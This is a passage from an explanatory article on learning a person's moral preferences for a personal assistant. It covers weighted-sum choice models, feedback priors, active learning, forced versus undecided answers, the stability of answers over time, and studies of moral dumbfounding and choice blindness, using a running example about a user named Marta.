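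These averages form the feedback prior $\bar\theta$, a first estimate of her weights based on her corrections. The program combines it with her choices by finding the weights that minimize

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \sigma\left((2y_t - 1)\,u_t^{\top}\theta\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2.$$

- **The choices.** The list $u_t$ holds the ten differences between the two actions in question $t$, and $y_t$ is 1 if she picked the first action and 0 if she picked the second. The factor $2y_t - 1$ is therefore 1 or −1, so that $\sigma$ always gives the probability of the action she actually picked. A choice to which the weights gave a 60% chance adds 0.51 to the total, and one to which they gave 35% adds 1.05.
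- **The penalty.** The second term pulls all the weights towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.
- **The feedback.** The third term pulls the weights towards $\bar\theta$. The program first rescales $\bar\theta$ to the same overall size as the weights estimated from choices alone, so $\mu$ expresses how far to trust the feedback relative to the choices. Setting $\mu$ to 0 ignores the feedback.

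The third term has a flaw similar to one in the Delft method. If the program never shows Marta a dimension, that dimension's entry in $\bar\theta$ stays at zero, and the formula pulls her weight on it towards indifference even though she has expressed no view.

### What the experiments found

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people. After five practice rounds, each person made 20 choices between two actions, answering the question "Which action is more ethical or understandable?" To measure held-out accuracy, the program estimated a person's weights from 19 choices and predicted the remaining one, repeating this until it had predicted each choice once. In a parallel study, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

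| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding feedback: confirm or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding feedback: change the level | +2.3 | +2.6 |

For the dilemmas, these gains amount to about 1.6, 0.9 and 0.5 more correct predictions out of 20. Each row comes from a different group of participants, so the gains can't simply be added. Confirming and removing did better than changing levels, which is surprising because changing levels gives the program more information. But judging from the reported effect sizes, chance could explain the difference between 4.5 and 2.3 points.

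Ten random dimensions are a weak baseline because they discard most of what distinguishes the options. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, gives a stronger baseline by finding the ten dimensions that preserve as much of the variation between options as possible. The named dimensions predicted better than these on dilemmas and about equally well on films, so making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy.

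The gains from feedback depend on choosing $\mu$ and $\lambda$ well. The figures in the table use values that the researchers tuned after the experiment, each time on participants other than those they scored. With the values used during the experiment, named dimensions added 7.3 points on dilemmas, confirming or removing added 1.8, and changing levels added 1.1, which was not statistically significant. Those values had made the estimates rely too heavily on the feedback. For a new kind of decision, Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot with about 50 people to set $\mu$.

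Feedback helped most when there were few choices to learn from, and less as choices accumulated. This is encouraging for personal assistants, whose users will probably answer a dozen questions rather than a hundred.

The study compares each person's model with other models of the same person, but not with a model that gives everyone the same weights. This gap in the evidence matters more for personal profiles. If most people favour moral integrity, a program can learn that preference from Marta's answers and predict her choices well without finding anything that distinguishes her from other people.

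A shared model, which gives everyone the same weights, can predict people's ratings almost as well as one that uses personal information. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed ratings of AI responses by 1,396 people, who had a median of six conversations each. The shared model ordered 65.8% of pairs of responses correctly. The most useful kind of personal information raised this by 0.13 points, while improving the shared model raised it by 1.11. The researchers also estimated each person's weights twice, from two random halves of their conversations, and the two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.021.

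Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, especially in how much they cared about the length of chatbot answers, but their simulations showed that six conversations are too few to measure such differences for each person. People may also disagree more about ethics than about chatbot answers. Still, a personal profile should be used only if it predicts its owner's choices better than the average person's weights do, and researchers can check this with data they already have.

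### Liking a profile is not evidence that it predicts

At the end of the experiment, participants saw two summaries of their own preferences, one based on choices alone and one that also used their feedback, and stated which they preferred. They also rated a prediction from each model. In the film study, confirming or removing statements changed accuracy by −0.7 points with the tuned values and +0.1 with the live ones, neither distinguishable from zero. Yet these participants clearly preferred the summary that included their feedback, and they gave higher ratings to predictions from the model that used it. Their preference for the summary was about twice as strong as in the dilemma study, where feedback did improve accuracy.

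A likely reason is that people had removed the statements they disliked, so the summary contained fewer things to object to. Asking Marta whether her profile sounds like her therefore can't replace testing it on choices the program hasn't seen. Her approval still matters, because she may want her assistant to follow the principles she endorses even where her choices fall short of them. But then the profile records her aims, and a designer shouldn't present it as a forecast of what she would do.

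Chen and colleagues found a similar gap between the reasons people give and how they rate responses. People's stated reasons were much more repeatable than their estimated weights, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between halves of their conversations. But those reasons mostly reflected how good people thought a response was, and had little to do with measurable features such as length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, while their general priorities, such as factuality or creativity, didn't predict that weight. This suggests asking Marta a specific question, such as whether she would pay 3 euros more for certified coffee, instead of asking how important sustainability is to her.

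### Choosing the next question

People tire of long questionnaires, so active learning is meant to get more information from each answer by choosing the next question based on earlier ones. After Marta has bought the coffee at 3 euros extra and refused it at 8, asking about 5 euros would narrow down her limit, while asking about 20 would add almost no information.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tests two ways of choosing the next question. The simpler one picks the pair of options for which the current model's prediction is least certain. The Bayesian method tracks many plausible sets of weights and picks the question on which their predictions differ most. The difference matters because a question can be a close call under every plausible set of weights, and then the answer is mostly noise. A question about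 the certified coffee from far away is better, since one set of weights in the earlier table gives that coffee a 60% chance of being chosen and another gives it 35%.

The test used simulated people with 3 to 15 features to weigh and up to 50 questions to answer, and compared both methods with choosing questions at random. Active learning did better when the simulated people had stable weights that fitted the model. The Bayesian method also coped well with people whose answers were erratic only when two options were close, and with people who changed their minds early, if there were few features.

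In other conditions the advantage disappeared. When there were ten features and the person changed their mind after 20 or 30 questions, both methods did no better than random questions and sometimes worse, because they had chosen their questions to suit preferences the person no longer held. They also gained little or nothing over random questions when the weights fluctuated from one question to the next, when the person used many features missing from the model, or when there were few features and the person followed if-then rules that a weighted sum can't represent.

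Keswani and colleagues argue that such problems are especially likely with moral preferences, which people often work out while answering. No human participants took part, so it is unclear how often real questionnaires run into these problems. A cautious designer could begin with a fixed set of questions that separates the main features, and let the program choose only the last few. The answers used for testing should come from questions picked at random, because answers to the questions an active learner picks are unusually hard to predict. The answer format also matters, since learning was faster in the simulations in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) when people could report that they were undecided.

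### When a weighted sum is the wrong model

All the methods so far assume that considerations add up, and that each has the same weight whatever else is true. The philosopher Shelly Kagan called this "the additive fallacy". For example, Marta might let anyone who is ill go ahead of her, however long she has waited, and consider her own wait only when the other person is well. If so, no single weight on waiting time fits both cases.

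Weighted sums also handle absolute refusals poorly, because enough of one thing always makes up for another. At 0.2 per euro, Marta has a 95% chance of giving up the certificate to save 20 euros. Someone who refuses to lie at any price, or a vegetarian who would not order meat even if it were free, doesn't decide this way. Market researchers face the same problem in conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each attribute of a product contributes to people's choices. *ConjointNet* (2025) notes that simple sums work best when attributes are independent, and that researchers usually have to specify in advance which attributes affect each other.

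Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, designed a model around the shortcuts that people report using when they decide which of two patients should get a kidney. Some treat the number of dependents as a yes-or-no question, for example, and ignore how many there are. The model works in two stages. It first converts each feature $i$ into a contribution $h_i$, and then compares the totals:

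$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \left[h_i(a_i) - h_i(b_i)\right]\right).$$

If every $h_i$ is a straight line, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with weights. But the program can also learn a step to represent a threshold, or a curve that flattens out to represent diminishing returns. One feature's contribution can depend on the value of another, which would capture Marta's rule about illness and waiting.

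For one participant, the first dependent mattered far more than the second, and the years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. A linear model would have given each additional dependent the same weight. The two-stage model predicted 78% of this person's held-out choices, compared with 76% for a model with ordinary weights. In two studies, with 15 and 40 participants, the two-stage model averaged 90% accuracy in both, while the model with ordinary weights averaged 90% and 89%.

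The main benefit is therefore what the profile records. Two models that give the same answer to nearly every question asked can still give different answers in a new situation, such as a choice between a patient with two dependents and one with six. A person can also see a step or a curve and object to it, although Cousins and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand these models or trust them more.

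Flexible models also need more answers, because estimating a curve takes more data than estimating a single weight. Keswani and colleagues report that participants in the research that supplied the kidney data answered 60 comparisons in each of ten daily sessions. Few people will do that to set up a shopping assistant. With only one or two dozen answers, a designer is probably better off estimating a few simple weights and asking the person directly what they would always refuse to do.

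## When a forced choice misrepresents what a person thinks

The models that estimate weights usually learn from two-option questions and treat whichever option Marta picks as the one she prefers. This assumes that she can judge each case on its own and that she has a preference to report. Flanigan and Si work out what goes wrong when either assumption fails.

One approach starts from internal pluralism, the idea that one person judges by several standards at once, and that these can conflict with no agreed way to resolve the conflict. In this approach, the standards are called priorities, and each has a weight. A priority ranks whole decision rules, each of which assigns an action to every situation the software could face. Anyone can apply the priority "Help people who are ill" one case at a time, but "Don't always be the one who gives way" is harder to apply that way because it concerns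 the pattern of decisions across cases.

### Priorities about the pattern of decisions

Suppose Marta has two early appointments a year, and each time someone with a later appointment wants hers. She thinks it fair to give up one and keep the other, and doesn't mind which. A rule scores 1 on this priority if it gives up exactly one appointment, and 0 if it gives up both or neither. She is then asked, in a scenario, about one of the two appointments.

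| What happens to her other slot | Score if she gives up this one | Score if she keeps this one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps it | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| She gives it up | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The scenario doesn't mention the other slot, so Marta can't tell which row applies. If she treats the rows as equally likely, the differences cancel and fairness gives her no reason to answer either way. Something else will then decide her answer, such as a mild preference for getting errands done early. Suppose she gives fairness a weight of 0.9 and convenience, measured as the share of slots she keeps, a weight of 0.1. A program that learns from her answers detects only the convenience and infers that she wants to keep both slots. By her own weights, keeping both scores 0.10, while giving up one scores 0.95.

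Flanigan and Si call a priority like this perfectly inseparable. On every question, half of the possible rules for the remaining cases favour one answer and half favour the other, by the same amount. They prove that removing such a priority from someone's model changes nothing about her pattern of answers except how noisy they look. Its weight could be anything from 0 up to (but not including) 1, and no number of forced pairwise comparisons can narrow that range, even if we know in advance that she might hold the priority.

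The proof assumes that people treat all possible rules for the other cases alike. If Marta pictured her assistant behaving much as she does now, the two rows wouldn't cancel exactly. But partial cancellation can mislead a program too. If she wanted to give up slightly more than half of her slots, each answer would lean slightly towards giving up the slot. A standard model could fit those answers perfectly by representing her as wanting to give up every slot, which she would dislike almost as much as giving up none.

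Flanigan and Si's examples are about public decisions, such as making sure that nobody does too badly over the long run or that each group gets its share. People probably have similar aims in their private lives, such as taking turns with a neighbour or keeping charitable gifts within a yearly budget.

### Torn or indifferent

Marta may also have no settled answer to a case that she can judge perfectly well on its own. To represent this, the model adds up the weighted reasons for each option separately, as $s^+$ for the first and $s^-$ for the second, and then calculates

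$$r = s^+ + s^-, \qquad \kappa = s^+ - s^-.$$

The total $r$ shows how much is at stake for her, and the difference $\kappa$ shows which option her reasons favor. She is indifferent if $r$ is below a threshold $\tau_r$. She is in conflict if $r$ is at least $\tau_r$ but the difference is small relative to the total ($|\kappa| < \tau_\kappa r$). Otherwise she has an answer. The next table applies this to two invented cases, with both thresholds set to 0.25.

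| Case | Reasons to swap | Reasons to keep | Total | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man in a wheelchair wants her slot, but she has to collect her father from hospital | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.02 | Conflict |
| A stranger asks to trade 9:10 for her 9:05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Indifference |

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference. At the noise level in Flanigan and Si's simulations, it gives Marta a 55% chance of swapping in each case, so it treats both as the same weak preference. But she wouldn't care what her assistant did about the five minutes, and she would probably want a say about her father. Flanigan and Si show that Bradley-Terry is the special case of their model in which both thresholds are zero and every priority applies case by case. A designer who uses it therefore assumes that people are never conflicted or indifferent.

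### What forcing an answer costs

To measure the harm done by forced choices, Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people with five priorities each. A program had them compare candidates for a scarce good until its estimates of how much weight they gave each priority settled, then used those estimates to choose among five candidates. The simulated people had to answer even when they were undecided, and in those cases they answered in ways the program didn't account for. The losses below are percentages of the gap in value between the best and worst available choices.

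| What people did when undecided | Average loss | Loss on the worst possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority that gave a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forcing an answer therefore did little harm on ordinary decisions, but it harmed the estimated weights more, with errors of 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. When people fell back on their most important priority, the estimates gave it too much weight in 38 of 40 runs, by 0.13 on average on a scale where all the weights add up to 1.

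In a second set of simulations, people could say they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, the program needed about 25 questions to bring the total error in the weights below 0.05, out of a maximum of 2. With forced answers, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though these simulated people followed the program's assumptions exactly. The error was largest, at 0.34 after 100 questions, when people could say they were undecided but the program discarded those answers.

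An undecided answer is very useful for finding the most Marta would pay extra for the certified coffee. If she would pay 3 euros, her limit is probably above 3. If she can't decide at 5 euros, her limit is close to 5. A program that gets only forced answers has to narrow down her limit by testing prices above and below it.

The program learned almost as fast from a single "undecided" answer as from separate answers for conflict and indifference. Forced answers did better only when the simulated people were undecided about most things. Flanigan and Si point out that real people might claim to be undecided to save effort, and that the program chose its questions to be informative. Allowing "undecided" answers could help less in a fixed questionnaire like Exosoul's.

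### What people do when they may decline to choose

Experiments suggest that forced choices hide a good deal of indecision. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups the same 15 choices between patients who needed a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also flip a coin. The second group flipped a coin in 275 of its 930 answers (30%).

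On one question, 54 of the 60 people in the first group, who had to pick a patient, chose the same one. In the second group, who could also flip a coin, only 22 of 62 chose that patient and 35 flipped the coin. If undecided people had answered at random when forced to choose, the first group's answers could hardly have been so one-sided. People probably leaned slightly towards the same patient, but most didn't consider that leaning strong enough to decide who gets a kidney. McElfresh and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one patient has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. A model that learned from the forced answers would give the kidney to the lighter drinker because of a difference of one drink a week.

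There is no simple way to convert answers that include coin flips into forced answers. Over all 15 questions, the more popular patient received 83% of the forced answers. In the second group, that patient's share is 89% if coin flips are left out and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. McElfresh and colleagues tested both conversions statistically and rejected them.

People also seem to flip coins for different reasons. In a larger study, 106 people who used the coin at least once answered 40 random comparisons each, and the researchers tested which explanation best predicted each person's answers:

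- For 27% of them, it was that the two patients had about equally strong claims.
- For 21%, it was that both patients had strong claims.
- For 10%, oddly, it was that one patient's claim was much stronger.
- For 8%, it was that neither patient had a strong claim.

The explanation that people flip a coin unless one patient is better in every respect was not the best fit for anyone. A neural network, which offers no explanation, predicted answers best for another 28% of people. The researchers fitted each model to only 20 answers per person, and the explanations often predicted about equally well, so the match between a person and an explanation is uncertain. Some people may also have chosen the coin flip because they had no trouble deciding that a lottery was the fair solution, and a questionnaire should list that separately from "I can't decide".

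A forced choice can hide a person's doubts. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews in which 20 members of the American public thought aloud while deciding who should get a kidney. In one comparison, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant found the choice really difficult and, "in a spot of indecisiveness", went by the years gained. Another thought the pros and cons cancelled out and went by time on the waiting list. A third chose patient A and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A table of choices would record only one vote from each. It would also make waiting time look like the second participant's main consideration, though they used it only to break a tie.

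Six of the 20 interviewees were unsure of their judgments, and some said more information about the patients might change their answers. During the interview, four changed their minds about which features mattered. One first dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

Flanigan and Si went back to the transcripts to look for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews, and in 8 they found signs on two or more of the three comparisons. This is a generous count, since a phrase like "I guess" was enough. The interviewers had also picked two of the three comparisons because people in an earlier study found them difficult, so people would presumably be less indecisive about everyday choices, such as those involving coffee or queues.

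Using a language model to predict a user's answers creates a further problem, because these models rarely express indecision. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave several models the option of a coin flip in similar dilemmas and found that they chose it far less often than people do. Further training on a small set of human decisions made the models express more indecision, but their pattern of uncertainty still didn't match people's.

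### Options the question left out

Someone who struggles with a dilemma may have an answer that isn't on the list. Marta's assistant could offer her slot to the man in the wheelchair on condition that the office finds her another one before noon. It could also ask whether the office can deal with one of them by phone.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept something important from each side. The other changed the problem, for instance by bringing in a person or principle the original left out. Five people judged each dilemma, for a total of 1,535 judgments.

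| Who wrote the added options | Chose the compromise | Chose the reframed option | Chose either |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (164 dilemmas) | 34.8% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 (143 dilemmas) | 37.8% | 24.5% | 62.2% |

Picking at random among the four options would have produced 50% in the last column, so the added options were popular but not overwhelmingly so. They also had an advantage, because their writers were told to make them realistic, ethically defensible and able to ease the conflict, while the original options had to represent its two sides.

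Based on a language model's labels, the new options changed which values people's choices seemed to express. In the dilemmas written for AI systems, freedom and cooperation each gained more than 4 percentage points, while protection and justice each lost almost 4. The shifts are modest and come from a limited pool of participants, but a value ranking built from two-option questions could partly reflect which options the designer left out.

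A 2022 experiment that Choi and colleagues cite provides better evidence that people like compromises. The 1,745 participants faced a dilemma about war that included intermediate options, and 71% chose a compromise at least once.

### Why designers still force choices

Forced choices are quick to answer and easy to compare between people, and a designer can check a prediction against them without interpretation. Some real decisions are also forced. When the man in the wheelchair asks for Marta's slot, her assistant has to swap or not, and putting off the answer means keeping the slot. A forced answer at least shows which way a person leans, whereas "I can't decide" gives the assistant no instruction. If the decisions are minor, a simpler questionnaire is also worth the average loss of under 3% in the simulations.

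A designer can keep most of these advantages by asking in two steps. The first question offers both actions along with "I'm torn" and "I don't mind". Anyone who picks one of the last two then says what the assistant should do if it has to act without asking. The profile would then record both the person's leaning and how far to rely on it. None of these studies tried this combination, but it adds only one click to the hard cases. It also avoids assuming that everyone who is torn wants to be consulted. One of the kidney interviewees liked the idea of a computer deciding because it would spare them the guilt.

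Adding other options takes more work because somebody has to write them, but language models can help. In Choi and colleagues' head-to-head comparisons, GPT-5's compromises won 58% of the time and those written by people won 29%. Designers should still test the drafts on people, because models' choices can differ from theirs. Fifteen language models chose the added options 82% of the time when GPT-5 had written them and 41% of the time when people had, whereas human participants hardly distinguished between the two. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap. An open "something else" field would also capture solutions no writer thought of, provided the assistant can carry them out.

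For priorities about patterns, Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly. The program would first ask Marta to describe how her assistant should and shouldn't behave. It would then give her comparisons, ask for her reasons, add any new priority she mentions and use it to reinterpret her earlier answers. They haven't yet tried this with people, and they acknowledge that turning words into a formula is the weak point. For example, "share fairly" might mean giving up half of her slots, or never giving up two in a row.

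A designer would still need comparisons to find the weights. Many of the kidney interviewees said that weighing features against each other described how they decided, but they could say only which features counted for more, not by how much. If a priority concerns a pattern, the questions have to describe the pattern. Marta can tell which row of the first table she is in if she is asked, "You gave up your last slot. Would you give up this one too?" The designer could also show her two versions of a whole year, one in which she gives up every slot and one in which she gives up half, and ask which she prefers. Her assistant would then have to keep count of the slots it had already given away.

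## Testing whether the answers can be relied on

Every method described so far accepts a person's answers without testing them. If Marta says she would stop to help the post office clerk because he was struggling, her profile is reliable only if she would say so again next week, his trouble is her real reason, and she would actually stop. Any of these can be false while the others are true. Researchers have tested all three, mostly with dramatic cases such as scarce kidneys and electric shocks rather than everyday ones such as queues and appointments.

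### Asking the same question again

Most questionnaires ask each question once, so they can't detect answers that would change from one day to the next. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs came back in every session, with the patients' positions swapped and their features shuffled at random so that people would judge each pair afresh. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who gave at least half of the answers.

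They measured stability as the share of a person's choices that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who always picks the same patient scores 100%, and someone who splits evenly scores 50%. The table shows results from the larger study, in which each of the six pairs appeared twice per session.

| Type of pair | Answers that favoured the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
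| Three easy pairs | 99% or more | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Three controversial pairs | 53% to 72% | 85.8% to 87.9% |

People varied widely in how stable their answers were. On the controversial pairs, individual stability ranged from 50% to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 14 points. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. Boerstler and colleagues cite similar results from research on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgment when asked again.

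Carelessness explains little of this. Participants saw a confirmation window after each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. They also did not simply lose track of the details, since one of the easy pairs differed in all five features and choices on it were still 99% stable.

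The stability of people's answers depended more on how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and found that people changed their answers most often when those weights gave the two patients nearly equal total scores. On the controversial pairs, the gap in scores correlated with stability at 0.43. Some of these people may have been torn or indifferent but had to choose a patient.

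Close calls are the most useful questions for estimating weights because they reveal the most about where a person's limit lies, such as the price at which Marta stops buying certified coffee. But they are also the ones people are least likely to answer the same way twice.

### The limit on accuracy

If a person's answers vary from one asking to the next, no profile can predict all of them. Suppose that everyone gives their usual answer to a close question with probability $p$, independently each time. Two answers match if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one, so

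$$P(\text{match}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

With $p$ at 0.86, the chance that Marta gives the same answer twice is 0.74 + 0.02, or 76%. A program that predicts she will repeat today's answer would be right only about three times in four, even though she has a clear leaning.

People differ in how steady they are, which raises the figure somewhat. If $\mu$ is the average of $p$ and $\sigma$ its standard deviation between people, the average chance of a match is

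$$\mu^2 + (1-\mu)^2 + 2\sigma^2.$$

With an average of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.14, the last term adds 4 points and the result is about 80%. Some of the measured spread is due to chance, because most people saw each pair only 10 to 20 times. Correcting for this lowers the result to 78% or 79%. These figures follow from the published averages but do not appear in the paper.

The next table returns to the simpler case, in which everyone's stability is 86%.

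| How a program predicts Marta's next answer to a close question | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% |
| Repeats one earlier answer | 76% |
| Repeats the majority of three earlier answers | 82% |
| Knows her usual answer for certain | 86% |

However much data it used, a profile could not predict more than 86% of Marta's answers to such questions, and one that predicted 80% would do about as well as her own earlier answer. On easy questions the limit is about 99%. A profile's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many close calls the test contains, so 80% on one questionnaire may be a better result than 90% on another. The limit may also explain why Cousins and colleagues' two-stage model and a model with ordinary weights both averaged about 90% on kidney decisions. If both were near the limit, held-out accuracy could not show which one described people better.

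### Noise or a change of mind

A person who answers differently the second time may have wavered at random or changed their mind. A profile should average out random variation but reflect a real change of view. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to tell the two apart in a larger group. Of 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three valid sessions, usually about two days apart. Each patient now had eight features, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so more often when the decision was close for them and when they seemed to be weighing many features.

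The researchers also fitted a model to each session's answers and measured how closely each person's models agreed across sessions. They then split people at the median on both measures.

| | Models stayed similar | Models changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Steadier answers** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Less steady answers** | 55 people | 153 people |

People with steadier answers came to rely more on their most important feature over the sessions. The 55 people with less steady answers but similar models kept weighing many features in much the same way. The 153 people in the last group seemed to shift their weights between sessions, and they spent less time on each decision than the 55 did.

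The table can't show how common instability is, because a split at the median labels about half of any group unsteady. A changed model also doesn't prove that a person changed their mind, because sixty answers are few enough that two sessions can produce different models even if the person's weights stay the same. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating people who always followed the same strict rule. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated person agreed on only 89% of all possible pairs. The figure for real people was 80%, so about half of their disagreement would have arisen even if they had been perfectly consistent.

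Models of two different people agreed on 73% of pairs. That is worrying for personal profiles, because it suggests that people resemble themselves from day to day only slightly more than they resemble strangers. The true gap is probably wider, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models that compared a person with themselves used one session each and were therefore noisier.

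Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't show why someone's answers changed. People who came to rely on one feature may have grown tired, in which case their early answers are the better guide, or they may have worked out what they thought, in which case the later ones are. Repeating a pair within a session helps to separate noise from changes in conviction. Sessions average 22 minutes, and few people revise their convictions that quickly, so inconsistency within a session is mostly noise. Any additional inconsistency between sessions is a sign that convictions have changed.

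Instability also made people's answers harder to predict. A neural network trained on one person's answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for people who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both. Some of that gap arises because an unsteady person's held-out answers are noisy too, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. Among the 153 people unsteady on both measures, errors also tended to increase as more questions separated the training answers from the prediction. The study took about eight days, so some profiles may go out of date quickly, although the study was too short to show what happens over months.

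In one comparison that favours personal profiles, a language model trained on half of everyone's answers together did worse than the personal models in all four groups. But that model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and a stronger shared model might have closed the gap. Each participant had given about 180 answers or more, far more than users can be expected to give a personal assistant.

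### Whether people can explain their choices

Donati and colleagues use a person's reasons to decide whether to keep an answer, and the Delft methods let reasons override choices. Both assume that the reasons people give influenced their choices.

The best-known challenge to that assumption is moral dumbfounding, in which people maintain a moral judgment after running out of reasons for it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues reported it in 2000, in an unpublished study of 31 students at the University of Virginia. The students heard a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer then countered each objection, usually by pointing out that nobody in the story came to harm. The share of students who said the siblings' behavior was acceptable rose only from 20% to 32%. Many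 of the rest said something like "I just know it's wrong". Haidt concluded that a feeling such as disgust produces the judgment and that people look for reasons afterwards.

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argue that the students had reasons but stopped voicing them. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. The claim that the relationship would not suffer scored 25 on average, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences scored 20.

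They then repeated the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. Those 21 chose about two reasons each from a printed list before the interviewer argued back, and almost none afterwards. Fifteen picked the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet still none of the 21 believed that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all 17 agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressed to drop them, or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm would follow.

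In a further study of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues counted someone as dumbfounded only if they accepted that the act was harmless, believed that harmless acts are not wrong, and still condemned it after an interviewer pointed out the contradiction. One student qualified, giving an estimate of 1 in 53. That estimate is too low, because only 14 of the students held both beliefs and so could have qualified, but even 1 in 14 is far below what Haidt's interviews implied.

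People can also have a reason for a judgment without having based the judgment on it. Royzman and colleagues grant that some students may have expected harm because they already thought the act was wrong. Their results undermine the claim that people have no reasons for their judgments, but don't show that the reasons came before the judgments.

The more useful finding for a questionnaire is that arguing with people changed what they said but not what they believed, so an assistant that asks Marta for her reasons shouldn't debate them. She also needs a way to say that she doesn't believe part of the scenario, such as a free-text box, because a rating scale can't record that. If she reads that nobody will miss the fruit but rates the effects on others a 5, a program might treat her answer as careless when she just doesn't believe what she read.

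Distraction may matter too. *Moral Dumbfounding* quotes a report by Haidt and Bjorklund that giving people a second task increased dumbfounding but left their judgments unchanged. Someone who fills in a questionnaire on a crowded bus may therefore make her usual choices but give poorer reasons for them.

### Defending an answer one never gave

More troubling evidence comes from an experiment that used a stage trick to reverse some of people's answers. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. One statement was that large-scale surveillance of e-mail should be forbidden as a means of fighting crime and terrorism. When participants turned the page, a strip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed altered versions underneath.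 The surveillance statement now said "permitted" instead of "forbidden", but the participant's rating was unchanged. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now had the opposite meaning.

Participants noticed 47% of the reversals, even counting cases where they only said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Of the 160 people, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations. They unanimously judged 53% of participants to have argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once.

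The participants weren't indifferent, since the reversals they missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and they missed 31% of the reversals of the most extreme ratings. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals, but politically active people noticed them more often on current political issues.

Some people probably trusted the form they had just filled in over their own memory, which is reasonable. That helps explain why they missed the reversals, but not why they then argued fluently for the reversed answers. For unaltered answers, the raters' estimates of people's positions correlated at 0.59 with people's own ratings. For reversed answers that people had accepted, the estimates correlated at 0.71 with the false positions. The invented explanations therefore fitted the answers at least as well as the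 explanations of unaltered answers did.

Hall and colleagues show that a good fit between an answer and its explanation isn't evidence that the explanation is true, though they don't show that people invent their reasons when nobody deceives them. A check that compares answers with explanations, such as Donati and colleagues' index, could accept a sincere defence of an answer the person never gave. Free text is no safer than ratings in this respect, since Hall and colleagues' participants explained themselves in their own words.

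The result also suggests a problem with the advice to show people their profiles and let them correct mistakes. If Marta's assistant has recorded the wrong answer and asks her to confirm it, she may well agree and give reasons for it. Asking her the question again before she sees the record would avoid this.

Asking people for their reasons can affect what they choose. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, in which some people had to think about their reasons and others had to rely on intuition. Those who thought about their reasons were more likely to oppose actions that caused harm and to support actions that prevented it. After one or two scenarios in Exosoul's questionnaire, respondents know that they will have to rate their reasons, so their later choices may be more reflective than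 the ones they make in a real queue. This is useful if the profile should record their considered views, but a drawback if it should predict their behaviour.

### Whether people know their own weights

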